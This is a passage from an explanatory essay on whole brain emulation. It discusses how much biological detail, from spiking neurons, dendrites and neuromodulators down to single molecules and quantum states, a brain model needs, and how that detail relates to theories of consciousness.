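and when v reaches 30 millivolts, v drops to c and u increases by d. The squared term makes the voltage shoot up once it passes a certain point, much as the sodium channels do. The variable u stands for all the slower processes that pull it back down, and different values of a, b, c and d give different types of neuron. Izhikevich derived the model by working out which geometrical features of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations produce the firing patterns, and keeping only those.

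Builders hope to find this kind of saving in computation at a cut-off. But none of the four numbers corresponds to a particular ion channel, so the model can't predict what happens if a drug blocks that channel. The comparison also covers only current that enters at the cell body. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that including the dendrites would multiply the computation required by another thousand to ten thousand. They also cite a 2006 review that concluded that models with a few compartments can do most of the computations known to matter biologically, with the possible exception of some nonlinear processing in dendrites.

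### Copying a pyramidal cell with an artificial network

That exception may be large. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured it by training artificial neural networks to imitate model neurons. Each network received the spikes arriving at every synapse and predicted, millisecond by millisecond, whether the neuron would fire. They began with an integrate-and-fire neuron that had 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit copied it almost perfectly.

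They then tried a compartmental model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex, with 12 ion channels in each dendritic compartment. Ordinary fully connected networks failed, but a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every moment in time, worked with seven layers of 128 units each. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight layers.

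Most of this depth came from one type of receptor. NMDA receptors are channels that open in response to the neurotransmitter glutamate, but magnesium ions block them at the resting voltage. A higher voltage loosens the block, and in this model a rise from −70 to −40 millivolts increases the conductance roughly tenfold. Active synapses on the same branch therefore help open one another's channels, and the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the team removed the NMDA receptors and left only AMPA receptors, whose conductance doesn't depend on voltage, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This network and the deeper one each accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the cell body's voltage.

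The simplified cell was still more complex than a point neuron, since the single unit that had copied the integrate-and-fire neuron could not copy it. But without NMDA receptors, the cell's farthest branches, the apical tuft, had little effect on its output, and the network gave the synapses there almost no weight.

Seven layers is an upper limit, as Beniaguev and colleagues point out, because a smaller network might do equally well and their training may have failed to find it. They also copied a compartmental model rather than a real neuron, so the network reproduces that model's errors. Its accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, the network assigns a higher spike probability to the first 99.1 per cent of the time. But a cell that fires once a second has no spike in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a false-alarm rate of just 0.2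 per cent would add two false spikes for every real one. Some of those would be real spikes predicted slightly early or late. Still, in a brain made of such copies, each error would reach thousands of other cells, and the team tested only single neurons.

The result is often read as showing how complex a neuron is. Beniaguev and colleagues read it this way and conclude that cortical networks are "deeper" than their wiring diagrams suggest. A level 4 emulation of a mammal that replaced every pyramidal cell with an integrate-and-fire unit would therefore discard a computation that takes several layers of artificial units to restore.

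Yet the artificial network has no membrane, ion channels or dendrites, and it predicts the spikes several orders of magnitude faster than the compartmental model does. So the same result also suggests that a quite different mechanism can do the neuron's job. This is compatible with the first reading, which is about how much the neuron computes rather than what has to do the computing. Like Koene's black-box formulas, the network only simulates the inside of the neuron. A brain built from such networks could still emulate the spikes passing between neurons, as long as nothing outside a neuron depends on how it produces its spikes.

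The obvious difficulty is learning, because how a synapse changes depends partly on the voltage and calcium near it, and the copy predicts only the voltage at the cell body and the spikes. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning would alter only the connections into the first layer and leave the deeper layers fixed, but a builder would still need a rule for making those changes. A neuromodulator that altered the dendrites' channels would also change the function that the deeper layers reproduce, so the cell would probably need to be copied again. The published network performed well on inputs very unlike those in its training, but that tested new inputs to the same cell, and a cell whose channels have changed is a harder case. Some theories of consciousness also give dendrites a role of their own, and on those theories the replacement would matter even if the copy predicted every spike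 correctly.

### Different channels, same rhythm

A builder who chooses level 5 has to find out how many channels of each kind a neuron has. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how precise those numbers need to be by modelling the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. Three types of neuron in the circuit fire bursts in a fixed order, and the team modelled each type as one cell.

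They gave each of the circuit's seven synapses five or six possible strengths, from zero to a level that almost completely controls the receiving cell. They also used five versions of each of two neurons and six of the third. That makes 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 possible circuits, and they simulated all of them. About 4 million, or 20 per cent, produced bursts in the right order. They compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. Of the simulated circuits, 452,516, or 2.2 per cent, were within the normal range on all 15.

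These successful circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested, while the seventh nearly always had to be weak. Even among circuits that matched one another to within 10 per cent on all 15 measurements, most synapses covered the full range.

The finding has limits. Nearly 98 per cent of the circuits failed, and circuits with identical synapses produced quite different rhythms when their neurons differed. Whether a circuit works depends on how its conductances combine. Suppose a circuit works when the product of two conductances is 10 and fails otherwise. Values of 1 and 10 work, as do 10 and 1, but averaging the two circuits gives 5.5 for both conductances, and a product of about 30. Builders who average measurements from many animals could therefore end up with a circuit that no animal has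 and that doesn't work. Sandberg and Bostrom also cite work on single neurons in which the good settings formed fairly isolated groups, so a model still needs precise fitting.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. A search like this finds circuits that could work, but evolution or development may use only a few of them. The worry is reasonable, although experimenters have found that the channels of the same identified neuron differ severalfold between animals. Parameters also vary widely in a much simpler kind of model. In the artificial pyloric circuits of *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their permitted ranges, even though every circuit fired in the same order.

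If many sets of channels produce the same rhythm under normal conditions, an emulation of that rhythm doesn't need the animal's exact set, and the cut-off can lie above the level of individual conductances. But when later experimenters warmed such circuits or stressed them in other ways, rhythms that had looked alike broke down differently.

Suppose, for example, that a rhythm depends on the sum of two currents, and the sum has to be 10. One circuit has 8 of the first current and 2 of the second, and another has 2 and 8. Warming by ten degrees doubles the first current and triples the second. The sums are now 22 and 28, so the circuits no longer behave alike. The sum is enough to predict what a circuit will do at the original temperature, but a model that allows the temperature to change has to keep the two currents separate. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls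 such hidden differences "cryptic" and notes that injecting current into a rhythmic network can also expose them.

Temperature is a manageable problem for a human emulation, because a mammal's brain stays within a few degrees and a programmer can leave out fevers. Other disturbances are harder to exclude. Hormones, drugs and lack of sleep all act on channels and synapses, and neuromodulators do so constantly. Prinz and colleagues point out that the real pyloric circuit produces many different rhythms under different modulators, and that many of their successful model circuits might fail if they had to reproduce all of them. The range of conditions in which an emulation has to work therefore partly determines how fine its cut-off must be.

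The properties that matter most may also be the hardest to see. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* found that a model of this circuit tolerated changes to its synapses better than changes to its neurons' own channels. An electron microscope shows synapses well but shows very little about channels.

Recording from the neurons helps, but it doesn't always give a unique answer. In *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types*, Gouwens, Berg and colleagues (2018) fitted compartmental models to 170 neurons from the mouse visual cortex. An automated search adjusted the channel densities until the model's spikes resembled the real cell's. The models also responded fairly well to kinds of input not used in the fitting. But the team warns that other densities might have fitted equally well. The detailed models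 can therefore be less certain than a simpler family of integrate-and-fire models, which has a single best solution for each cell.

### Ten million detailed neurons on a supercomputer

The largest level 5 model of a mammal's cortex so far uses neurons of this kind. In November 2025, a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and that a second of brain time took at most 32 seconds to compute. Even much smaller detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than the brain.

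This is impressive as a test of feasibility. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts the run's computing rate at about 7.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The run took 32 seconds to simulate each second of brain time, so it used about 26 million operations per neuron per simulated millisecond, or about 20,000 times Izhikevich's figure for a single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment. Arkhipov thinks a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on the same machine.

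The model leaves out plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. Arkhipov himself said that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate."

The neurons are also simpler than their hundreds of compartments suggest. Neulite's *Publication*, a web page about the simulation software, describes them as "perisomatic", meaning that they have voltage-gated channels only at the cell body and their dendrites are passive cables. Gouwens and colleagues, who built their 170 neurons this way to save computing time, acknowledge that it affects how the cell combines its inputs. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the public version of the software places synapses at random positions within the connection rules and supports only one type of synapse, whose conductance rises and falls on a fixed schedule regardless of voltage. If the Fugaku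 run had the same restrictions, its neurons lacked NMDA receptors, which accounted for most of the depth in Beniaguev's network. They would then have the shape of level 5 neurons without the dendritic computation that is one of the main reasons for choosing level 5.

Point neurons still allow much larger models. In September 2026, Feng and colleagues reported a simulation of 86 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. It has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as the Fugaku model, and about twice as many synapses per neuron as the Fudan team's human-scale model of 2024. To save memory, the software can recalculate synapses from a formula as needed instead of storing them. Sandberg and Bostrom called an earlier model that used this method "rather ill suited for brain emulation". The objection still holds, because a person's memories depend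 on synapses that experience has changed individually, and no short formula will regenerate those.

The Fugaku simulation makes a useful experiment possible. The Allen Institute also has "all-active" versions of its neurons, with voltage-dependent channels in the dendrites. *Morphological variability may limit single-cell specificity to electric field stimulation* explains that the institute built them because those channels matter to how a cortical neuron turns input into output. Modellers could run the same piece of cortex with point neurons, passive dendrites and active dendrites, which is the comparison between levels that the roadmap calls for.

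## Do chemistry, glia and single molecules matter above their own scale?

Even a compartmental model with active dendrites usually treats the fluid around a neuron as constant. Levels 6 to 11 add what such a model leaves out, from transmitter concentrations to quantum states. A factor can affect the brain without needing detailed simulation. A model may need only a single number for body temperature, for example. For each factor, the builder has to ask whether it changes what the brain does, whether a few slow variables or a random term could replace it, and what experiment would show that the replacement had failed.

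### Neuromodulators

Researchers agree that neuromodulators change what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom think a model probably needs all of them, because they affect mood, learning and perception. In 2008 they counted more than 200, including many neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids), in addition to about ten major neurotransmitters.

The list of known transmitters was incomplete, but the genome gives a rough idea of how much was missing. It encodes about 800 receptors of the largest family, half of them sensory. In 2003, 150 to 200 of the others still had no known signalling molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom expected laboratories to match them all within about 20 years and to find some 50 new transmitters in the process. Unexpected kinds of transmitter are still possible. Worms, for example, turned out to use protons as a signal in the rhythm of defecation.

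Many neuromodulators spread through the fluid between cells, so a model can represent them as concentrations on a grid. In simulations that the roadmap cites, a single release of dopamine was detectable up to 20 micrometres away and had a half-life of 100 milliseconds. Dividing a human brain into cubes with sides of 20 micrometres would produce about 1.75 × 10¹¹ cubes. Storing one byte for each of 200 substances in every cube would take 35 terabytes, compared with 8,000 terabytes for level 4. A grid four times finer in every direction would still take only about 2,200 terabytes.

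Each neuron's response is difficult to model because it depends on which receptors the neuron has and on what else is acting on it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings of neuromodulators and neuropeptides are still sparse, and that most models leave neuromodulation out. The best test is to block one receptor in the tissue, remove its effect from the model and compare the two. The signal atlas similarly used mutant worms to identify which responses had bypassed the synapses.

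### Noradrenaline acts through astrocytes

For about eighty years, most neuroscientists assumed that noradrenaline (norepinephrine), a neuromodulator involved in arousal and effort, acts mainly on neurons. In May 2025, three studies in *Science* found that noradrenaline acted through astrocytes in flies, fish and mice. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior* describes all three.

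Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, studied how zebrafish larvae give up. They held each larva in gel with its tail free and projected moving stripes beneath it, which made it try to swim along. When its tail movements no longer affected the stripes, the larva first struggled harder and then stopped swimming for tens of seconds. Noradrenaline neurons drive both responses. They cause the second through astroglia, the fish's counterpart of astrocytes. The astroglia release ATP, which enzymes outside the cells turn into adenosine, and the adenosine excites neurons that suppress swimming.

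The team tested the steps in this chain separately. When they blocked the noradrenaline receptors that activate astroglia, the larvae still struggled but gave up less. Directly activating the astroglia raised ATP even while a drug silenced the neurons. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also made the larvae less likely to give up.

The mouse study, *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first appeared as a preprint and used slices of hippocampus, where noradrenaline weakens synapses. When the researchers targeted the relevant receptor gene in almost 90 per cent of neurons, noradrenaline weakened the synapses as much as before. When they targeted it in about three-quarters of the astrocytes instead, noradrenaline had no effect. This is strong evidence for one effect in one region. Noradrenaline may still act directly on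 neurons elsewhere, and the struggling phase in the fish didn't seem to need astroglia.

An emulation might not need detailed astrocytes to reproduce this, because the effect is slow. When Lefton's team activated the noradrenaline fibres once a second, the synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes of the last pulse. A model could use one extra variable, A, which lags behind the noradrenaline level N:

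τ dA/dt = N − A

If τ is 10 seconds and N jumps to a new level, A moves 18 per cent of the way towards that level in 2 seconds and 86 per cent in 20 seconds. In a model fish, N would drive the struggle at once, and A would stop the swimming later. One mouse astrocyte reaches about 100,000 synapses, so a variable for each astrocyte would add very little to the size of a model that already has several variables for each synapse.

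The fly study suggests that one variable is too few, because a model needs at least one more to record an astrocyte's history. Astrocytes from fly larvae did not respond to dopamine until they had been exposed to the fly's equivalent of noradrenaline, after which they put more dopamine receptors on their surface. The effects also differ between animals. Adenosine excites certain neurons in the fish, but in the mouse it makes synapses release less transmitter. Kevin Guttenplan, who worked on the fly study, told The Transmitter that the link between an astrocyte's calcium and its effects is less clear than in neurons. Builders therefore can't use the same rule for astrocytes everywhere.

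A stand-in also limits what the model can get right. If noradrenaline weakened the model's synapses directly, the model might match a healthy brain very well, but it would contain no adenosine for caffeine to block, so an emulated coffee drinker would notice that caffeine no longer had its usual effect.

### Electric fields

Sandberg and Bostrom expected ephaptic effects, in which neurons influence one another through electric fields, to matter only locally. In most of the brain, the fluid between cells and the insulating myelin around axons keep these effects weak. Later work makes them look somewhat more important. Costas Anastassiou and colleagues reported in 2011 that fields that changed a cortical neuron's voltage by less than half a millivolt could still shift the timing of its spikes, especially when the fields changed slowly.

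A model that already calculates the currents through the membrane needs little extra data to include this. In tissue of conductivity σ, a current I changes the voltage at a distance r by roughly

V = I / 4πσr

In tissue with a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre, a current of 1 nanoampere changes the voltage 50 micrometres away by about 5 microvolts. An equal and opposite current elsewhere on the same neuron partly cancels this change. One neuron therefore hardly affects its neighbours through such voltage changes, but a thousand neurons firing together might change the voltage by millivolts.

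Point neurons can't produce these fields, because the currents into and out of a neuron add up to zero, and if they all cross the membrane at one point, their fields cancel. Ephaptic effects therefore require level 5 or a separate correction at level 4. To find out whether these effects are worth including, modellers could switch the fields off in a compartmental model and see whether its spike times match the tissue's less closely.

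### Molecules that maintain a memory

The molecules in a synapse last days, weeks or at most months, but a memory can last a lifetime. In 2024 a team that included Todd Sacktor and André Fenton proposed an explanation, which Quanta Magazine's *The Molecular Bond That Helps Secure Your Memories* (2025) summarises. A protein called KIBRA attaches to strengthened synapses and holds an enzyme called PKMζ (PKM-zeta) there, which keeps the synapses strong. When one of these molecules breaks down, a new one replaces it, so the bond lasts longer than any single molecule in it.

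In *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*, members of the same team (Hsieh, Cano and colleagues, 2026) later tested an older memory. They trained mice to avoid the part of a rotating platform where they received a shock, and four weeks later injected the hippocampus with a drug that disrupts the PKMζ-KIBRA bond. Two days after the injection, when the drug had cleared, the mice no longer had the memory. The individual molecules last only a few days, so the mice could not have been relying on the original ones. Each group had only five mice, though.

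Hsieh and colleagues think that single pairs of KIBRA and PKMζ would eventually fall apart and disappear, but that larger complexes could act as templates for new molecules. The evidence for these complexes is still indirect and comes from the drug's effect and a structure predicted by the program AlphaFold 3. Their theory needs a cooperative step, in which existing complexes help new ones to form. A much simpler equation shows how this could store information:

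dx/dt = 2.5x² / (1 + x²) − x

Here x is the amount of complex at a synapse. The first term is formation and the second is loss, and they balance when x is 0, 0.5 or 2. x falls to 0 if it starts below 0.5 and settles at 2 if it starts above 0.5, however often the individual molecules change. A drug that briefly pushes x below 0.5 permanently erases the memory, as in the mice.

If real synapses work like this, a running emulation can leave out the molecules and store only each synapse's state. The scan might still have to measure those molecules, because a standard electron microscope image shows a synapse's size but not how much KIBRA or PKMζ it contains.

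Evidence also suggests that the role matters more than the particular molecule. Mice without PKMζ can still form long-term memories, which seemed to count against the theory. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues found in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial* that a related enzyme, PKCι/λ, takes over. In trained mice whose PKMζ had fallen to a quarter of normal, PKCι/λ rose to about four times its usual level. When the team removed both enzymes from the hippocampus, synaptic strengthening faded within one to two hours. The mice still learned during a session but had forgotten by the next day.

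The substitution fails in the medial prefrontal cortex, where synapses without PKMζ can't stay strengthened. The amount of protein also matters. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* reports that mice with about two and a half times the normal amount of KIBRA have worse spatial memory.

Much of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) raised a more basic doubt in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* They questioned whether the brain stores long-term memories through changes in synapses at all, although they acknowledged that the vast majority of studies support some role for synapses.

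### What neuroscientists think a memory is made of

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 came from a list of experts on memory traces and 279 had recently submitted work to a computational neuroscience conference. The response rates were only 12 and 7 per cent respectively, so the sample may not be representative, although the invitation didn't reveal the specific questions.

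One question was whether the structural basis of long-term memory "primarily consists of lasting changes in neuronal connectivity and ensembles of synaptic strengths", as opposed to "molecular or subcellular details". Of those who answered, 70.5 per cent agreed or strongly agreed. The question began with a statement that some neuroscientists hold this view and a citation to a paper, which may have encouraged people to agree.

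There was much less agreement about what a scanner would have to measure. A majority thought that reading a memory from a static brain would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. Atomic and finer details were the only ones that a majority would leave out. This can be consistent with the first answer, because the strength of a synapse could store the memory while its receptors could be the best way to read that strength in dead tissue.

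Survey respondents also estimated the chance that someone could, in theory, emulate an animal's long-term memories from its preserved brain. The median estimate was 40 per cent if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded from that animal. For the easier task of decoding at least some memories from a preserved brain, the median was 41 per cent, but few estimates were near it because they clustered around 10 and 75 per cent.

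McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, put the same statement about memory to people who work on preserving human bodies or brains for possible revival. They invited 46 people and 22 responded. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer, 17 agreed that memory depends mainly on connections and synaptic strengths.

They were more divided about molecular detail. Seventeen said images of traceable connections could convince them that a preserved brain had kept most of its memories and the person's identity. Nine said the same of maps of biomolecules, and four said no such measurement could convince them. One respondent wanted to know the location, number and type of receptors, while another wanted experiments to show that preserving connections preserves memories.

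These respondents chose to work in the field, and several of the paper's authors have financial or professional ties to preservation organisations, so they are probably more optimistic than most scientists. Their advice to preserve as much molecular structure as possible is still sensible, because later researchers can ignore detail they don't need but can't recover what has been lost.

### Restarting a silent brain

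A preserved brain has no electrical activity, and a scan can't record what it was doing before. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this isn't a serious problem, because people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had stopped. Surgeons sometimes produce a similar state by cooling a patient and stopping the circulation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that long-term memories survive this too.

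This is good evidence that long-term memory doesn't depend on continuous activity. An emulation would lose thoughts held in working memory, and the roadmap predicts amnesia for the time just before the scan.

The argument doesn't show that a builder can ignore chemistry. A cooled brain still has its proteins, and it can restore its own ion gradients when it warms up, whereas an emulation needs someone to choose its starting values. Even visible structure can be misleading. In the cold, some spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear, and they return in the same places on rewarming, so something else must preserve their positions. (Whether experience requires a living metabolism is a separate question.)

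### When concentrations can replace molecules

A concentration is a good substitute for individual molecules when there are enough molecules. If they move in and out of a small space independently, and N are present on average, the number typically varies by √N, which is a relative variation of 1/√N. That is 0.1 per cent for a million molecules and about 30 per cent for ten.

A synaptic spine is small enough for random variation in the number of ions to matter. In a spine with a volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres, a typical resting calcium concentration of 100 nanomolar is only six free ions, and that number varies by about 41 per cent. In a cell body of 2,000 cubic micrometres, the same concentration is 120,000 ions, and the number varies by 0.3 per cent. If a strong signal raises the spine's calcium a hundredfold, there are 600 ions and the variation falls to 4 per cent.

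Slow processes can smooth out much of this. A reaction that averages over 100 independent moments would reduce the 41 per cent fluctuation to about 4 per cent. But a reaction with a threshold can respond to a brief excess. If it starts only when 12 ions are present, a model with a steady level of six will never start it, although the real number is 12 or more about 2 per cent of the time. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that some signals inside spines, and the switching on of some genes, involve so few molecules that single random encounters can decide the outcome. The model may then need random whole numbers of molecules, but it can still ignore their exact positions, so it needs far less computation than level 10.

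Ion channels also open and close at random. If there are N channels and each is open with probability p, the relative variation in the number open is √((1 − p)/(pN)). With 10,000 channels and 1 per cent of them open, this is about 10 per cent, because only around 100 channels are open at once.

How much a single ion channel affects a neuron's voltage depends on where the channel is. An open sodium channel might carry 2 picoamperes. In a large neuron with a resistance of 100 megaohms, that current changes the voltage by at most 0.2 millivolts. In a very thin fibre with a resistance of 5 gigaohms, it could change the voltage by up to 10 millivolts, which may be enough to trigger a spike. Modellers can add random current of the right size to each compartment instead of simulating every channel. They can check the result by giving the model and a real neuron the same input many times and comparing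 how much their spike times vary.

### How far a small disturbance spreads

One extra spike could still have large consequences. Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond when a weak current stimulated the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They then made just one neuron fire a short train of spikes. The rats responded more often than in trials without stimulation, so one neuron could affect their behaviour, but on average the stimulation caused a response in only about 5 per cent of trials.

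Michael London and colleagues (2010) studied the same part of the rat cortex and estimated that one extra spike produces about 28 more in the neurons that receive it. If 1,500 neurons receive it, each one's chance of firing rises by only about 2 percentage points, but together they still produce many more than one extra spike.

A single channel that opens at the right moment could therefore trigger a spike, then dozens more, and perhaps change a decision. Random events happen in the cortex all the time, and London and colleagues calculated that amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by a few millivolts for reasons that carry no information. A brain that works reliably despite this noise can't depend on every spike arriving exactly on time, so they concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates. That would weaken the case for simulating every molecule.

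This is a good reason to replace random molecular events with a noise term, but it applies only to disturbances that normally occur in the brain. It doesn't show that the brain would tolerate a channel whose average behaviour is wrong, or noise twice as strong as usual. It also doesn't justify leaving out individual neurons, since Houweling and Brecht's rats could sometimes detect just one. Both experiments manipulated spikes, so they are better evidence about level 4 than about anything finer. Researchers could repeat them in an emulation by adding one spike, counting the spikes that follow and checking whether the emulation's decisions vary about as much as the animal's.

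### Quantum effects

Level 11 would matter if neurons used quantum superpositions, in which a particle is in a combination of several states at once. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates by the physicist Max Tegmark that this takes between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds for the ions in a spike and for microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells. Even the longest of these times is ten billion times shorter than a millisecond. Supporters of quantum theories of consciousness, including the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, reply that cells may have ways of protecting superpositions for much longer. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom knew of no evidence for quantum effects in the brain beyond those of ordinary chemistry, and of no brain function that seemed to require them. If the quantum theories were right, emulation might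 still be possible on a quantum computer, but it would need about 10¹⁶ quantum bits, one for each microtubule. In the 2025 survey, only 5.2 per cent of neuroscientists thought that reading a memory might require quantum-level measurements.

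## Does the level that preserves behaviour also preserve consciousness?

Every test described so far compares what a model does with what a brain does, so these tests could locate the cut-off level, which concerns only function and behaviour. Criterion 6b, a mind emulation, depends instead on the critical level, the coarsest description that keeps everything a system's consciousness depends on. The two levels may coincide, but their definitions do not guarantee it.

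Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence that different physical systems can share the same mental states. But observers could see only how an emulation behaves, so the argument holds only if experience accompanies behaviour. There are four possibilities.

| Where the critical level lies | What a faithful emulation at the cut-off would have | A view that fits |
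|---|---|---|
| Coarser than the cut-off | Consciousness, and more detail than consciousness needs | Global workspace theory, on which a broad architecture is enough |
| At the cut-off | Consciousness, with no detail to spare | Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, on its most cautious reading |
| Finer than the cut-off | The right behaviour, but perhaps different experience or none | Recurrent processing theory, if a model without the brain's feedback loops could match its behaviour |
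| Not on the ladder, because the physical hardware matters | Whatever the computer's hardware allows, however detailed the model | Integrated information theory and biological theories |

If the critical level is at the cut-off or coarser, emulating the brain at the cut-off also produces consciousness, because a detailed model keeps everything that a coarser description of it contains. But a very coarse critical level would have the uncomfortable consequence that a crude model that had lost its memories and failed criterion 4 might still have experiences.

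### Five kinds of description

The term "critical level" comes from Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. The team includes researchers from Google DeepMind as well as Rosas and Seth, whose work on closure came up earlier. The team sets aside what consciousness is and assumes only that experience depends on a system's organisation in some discoverable way. On this assumption, theories of consciousness disagree about how finely the system must be described.

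Their example is a program that sorts a list. It can use one of several algorithms, such as bubble sort or merge sort, and either a laptop or a person with index cards can carry out each one. A description of inputs and outputs doesn't distinguish between the algorithms. A description of the algorithm does, but it doesn't distinguish the laptop from the person with index cards. Each description is a coarse-graining of a more detailed one and supervenes on it, since fixing the details also fixes the coarse description.

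Chandaria and colleagues define the critical level as "the coarsest level that still retains the structure relevant to consciousness". Anything coarser merges systems that may differ in experience, and anything finer adds differences that don't matter. They also define it as the finest grain that any part of a theory requires. The two definitions agree if all levels can be placed in a single order from coarse to fine. For example, if a theory required both a certain algorithm and a self-regulating body, the body would be the finest requirement, and the level that includes it would also be the coarsest to keep both. They acknowledge that a single critical level is an idealisation, because some theories depend on relations between levels.

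They distinguish five levels of functional description, here from coarse to fine. (They number them as well, but their numbers have nothing to do with the roadmap's.)

| Description | What it keeps | Main theories placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Analytic behaviourism, on which being conscious just means behaving in certain ways |
| Computational | The algorithm that turns inputs into outputs | Global workspace, higher-order thought, recurrent processing, attention schema and predictive processing theories |
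| Intrinsic causal-structural | How the physical parts constrain one another | Integrated information theory; physical readings of global workspace, recurrent processing and predictive processing theories |
| Organismic | How a living body regulates and maintains itself | Searle's biological naturalism; Seth's beast machine theory |
| Organism-environment | How an organism's senses and movements fit its surroundings | Enactivism; sensorimotor contingency theory |

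The team treats theories that require a particular material or physical field as restrictions on what can fill a role at one of the five levels, rather than giving them a level of their own. For example, someone might agree that the parts of a conscious system must constrain one another, but insist that electromagnetic fields have to do the constraining.

The five steps aren't all changes of resolution, because moving from the organism-environment description to the organismic one removes the surroundings instead of describing them more coarsely. The team includes a level only if a serious theory locates consciousness there and the next coarser description can't express what that theory needs. The number of steps therefore depends on current theories, and a new theory could add a sixth.

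### How the five relate to the roadmap's eleven

The roadmap's levels differ in how much biological detail a model contains, while the five levels differ in what kind of fact about a system counts. A level 4 emulation on an ordinary computer reproduces the brain's behaviour and its computation down to the detail of spikes. A level 10 emulation on the same computer would reproduce far more detail, but still only as computation. The processor would fetch numbers from memory and update them on a schedule, and the transistors simulating one molecule would not push and pull on those simulating its neighbour.

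Chandaria and colleagues make this point about language models on graphics processors, and it applies equally to emulations. Almost all of the roadmap's levels therefore fall within their computational level and differ only in how much detail they simulate. Adding detail alone does not bring an emulation to the causal-structural level. That would require different hardware, such as neuromorphic chips, whose parts act on one another somewhat as neurons do. Similarly, a level 6 emulation can include a simulated metabolism, but the computer running it does not need to keep itself alive.

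Someone who is sure that the right computation is enough for consciousness still has to decide how closely an emulation must match the brain's computation. This is a case of what Henry Shevlin has called the specificity problem, the difficulty of telling which features of the human case are essential to consciousness.

If global workspace theory is right, an emulation seems to need little detail to be conscious. On this theory, many unconscious processes work in parallel on vision, memory, language and so on, and compete for access to a workspace with limited capacity. The winning information becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it to the other processes. A model at level 2 or 3 could have specialised modules, competition and broadcasting. Some researchers object that the theory explains which information a system can use and report, but not why any of it feels like something.

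According to recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals from early to later visual areas is unconscious, and experience arises when the later areas send signals back to the early ones and the two begin to influence each other. A coarse model could include these loops, but it might leave them out, because a deep enough network without feedback can in principle produce the same outputs.

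Whether that network would be conscious is less clear than it appears from the table. Chandaria and colleagues write that recurrent processing theory, as a computational theory, predicts no consciousness in purely feedforward networks. But elsewhere they write that the imitation is equivalent to the original on the computational reading, and that the two differ only on the physical reading. The answer depends on how much of the pattern of cause and effect counts as part of "the algorithm", which is the specificity problem again.

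Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, considers both global workspace theory and higher-order thought theory favourable to emulation. On higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the system has a thought about being in it. Many kinds of machinery could do the broadcasting that the first theory requires or the monitoring that the second requires, so if either theory is true, the critical level may be much coarser than the neuron.

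### Replacing a brain piece by piece

David Chalmers's replacement arguments don't rely on any of these theories. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) defends the principle of organisational invariance, which says that two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on the inputs. This is close to the roadmap's state x and update rule f. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a duplicate of you that was asleep wouldn't share your waking experiences.

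The fading-qualia argument starts from the opposite assumption and tries to show that it leads somewhere implausible.

1. Suppose a robot has the same organisation as a conscious person, with a silicon chip in place of each neuron, but has no experience.
2. Replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that does the same local job and converts electrical and chemical signals at its edges. Then replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips digitally. Continue until no neurons are left. The person's behaviour never changes.
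3. Experience is rich at the start and absent at the end, so it either vanishes at a single step or fades over many.
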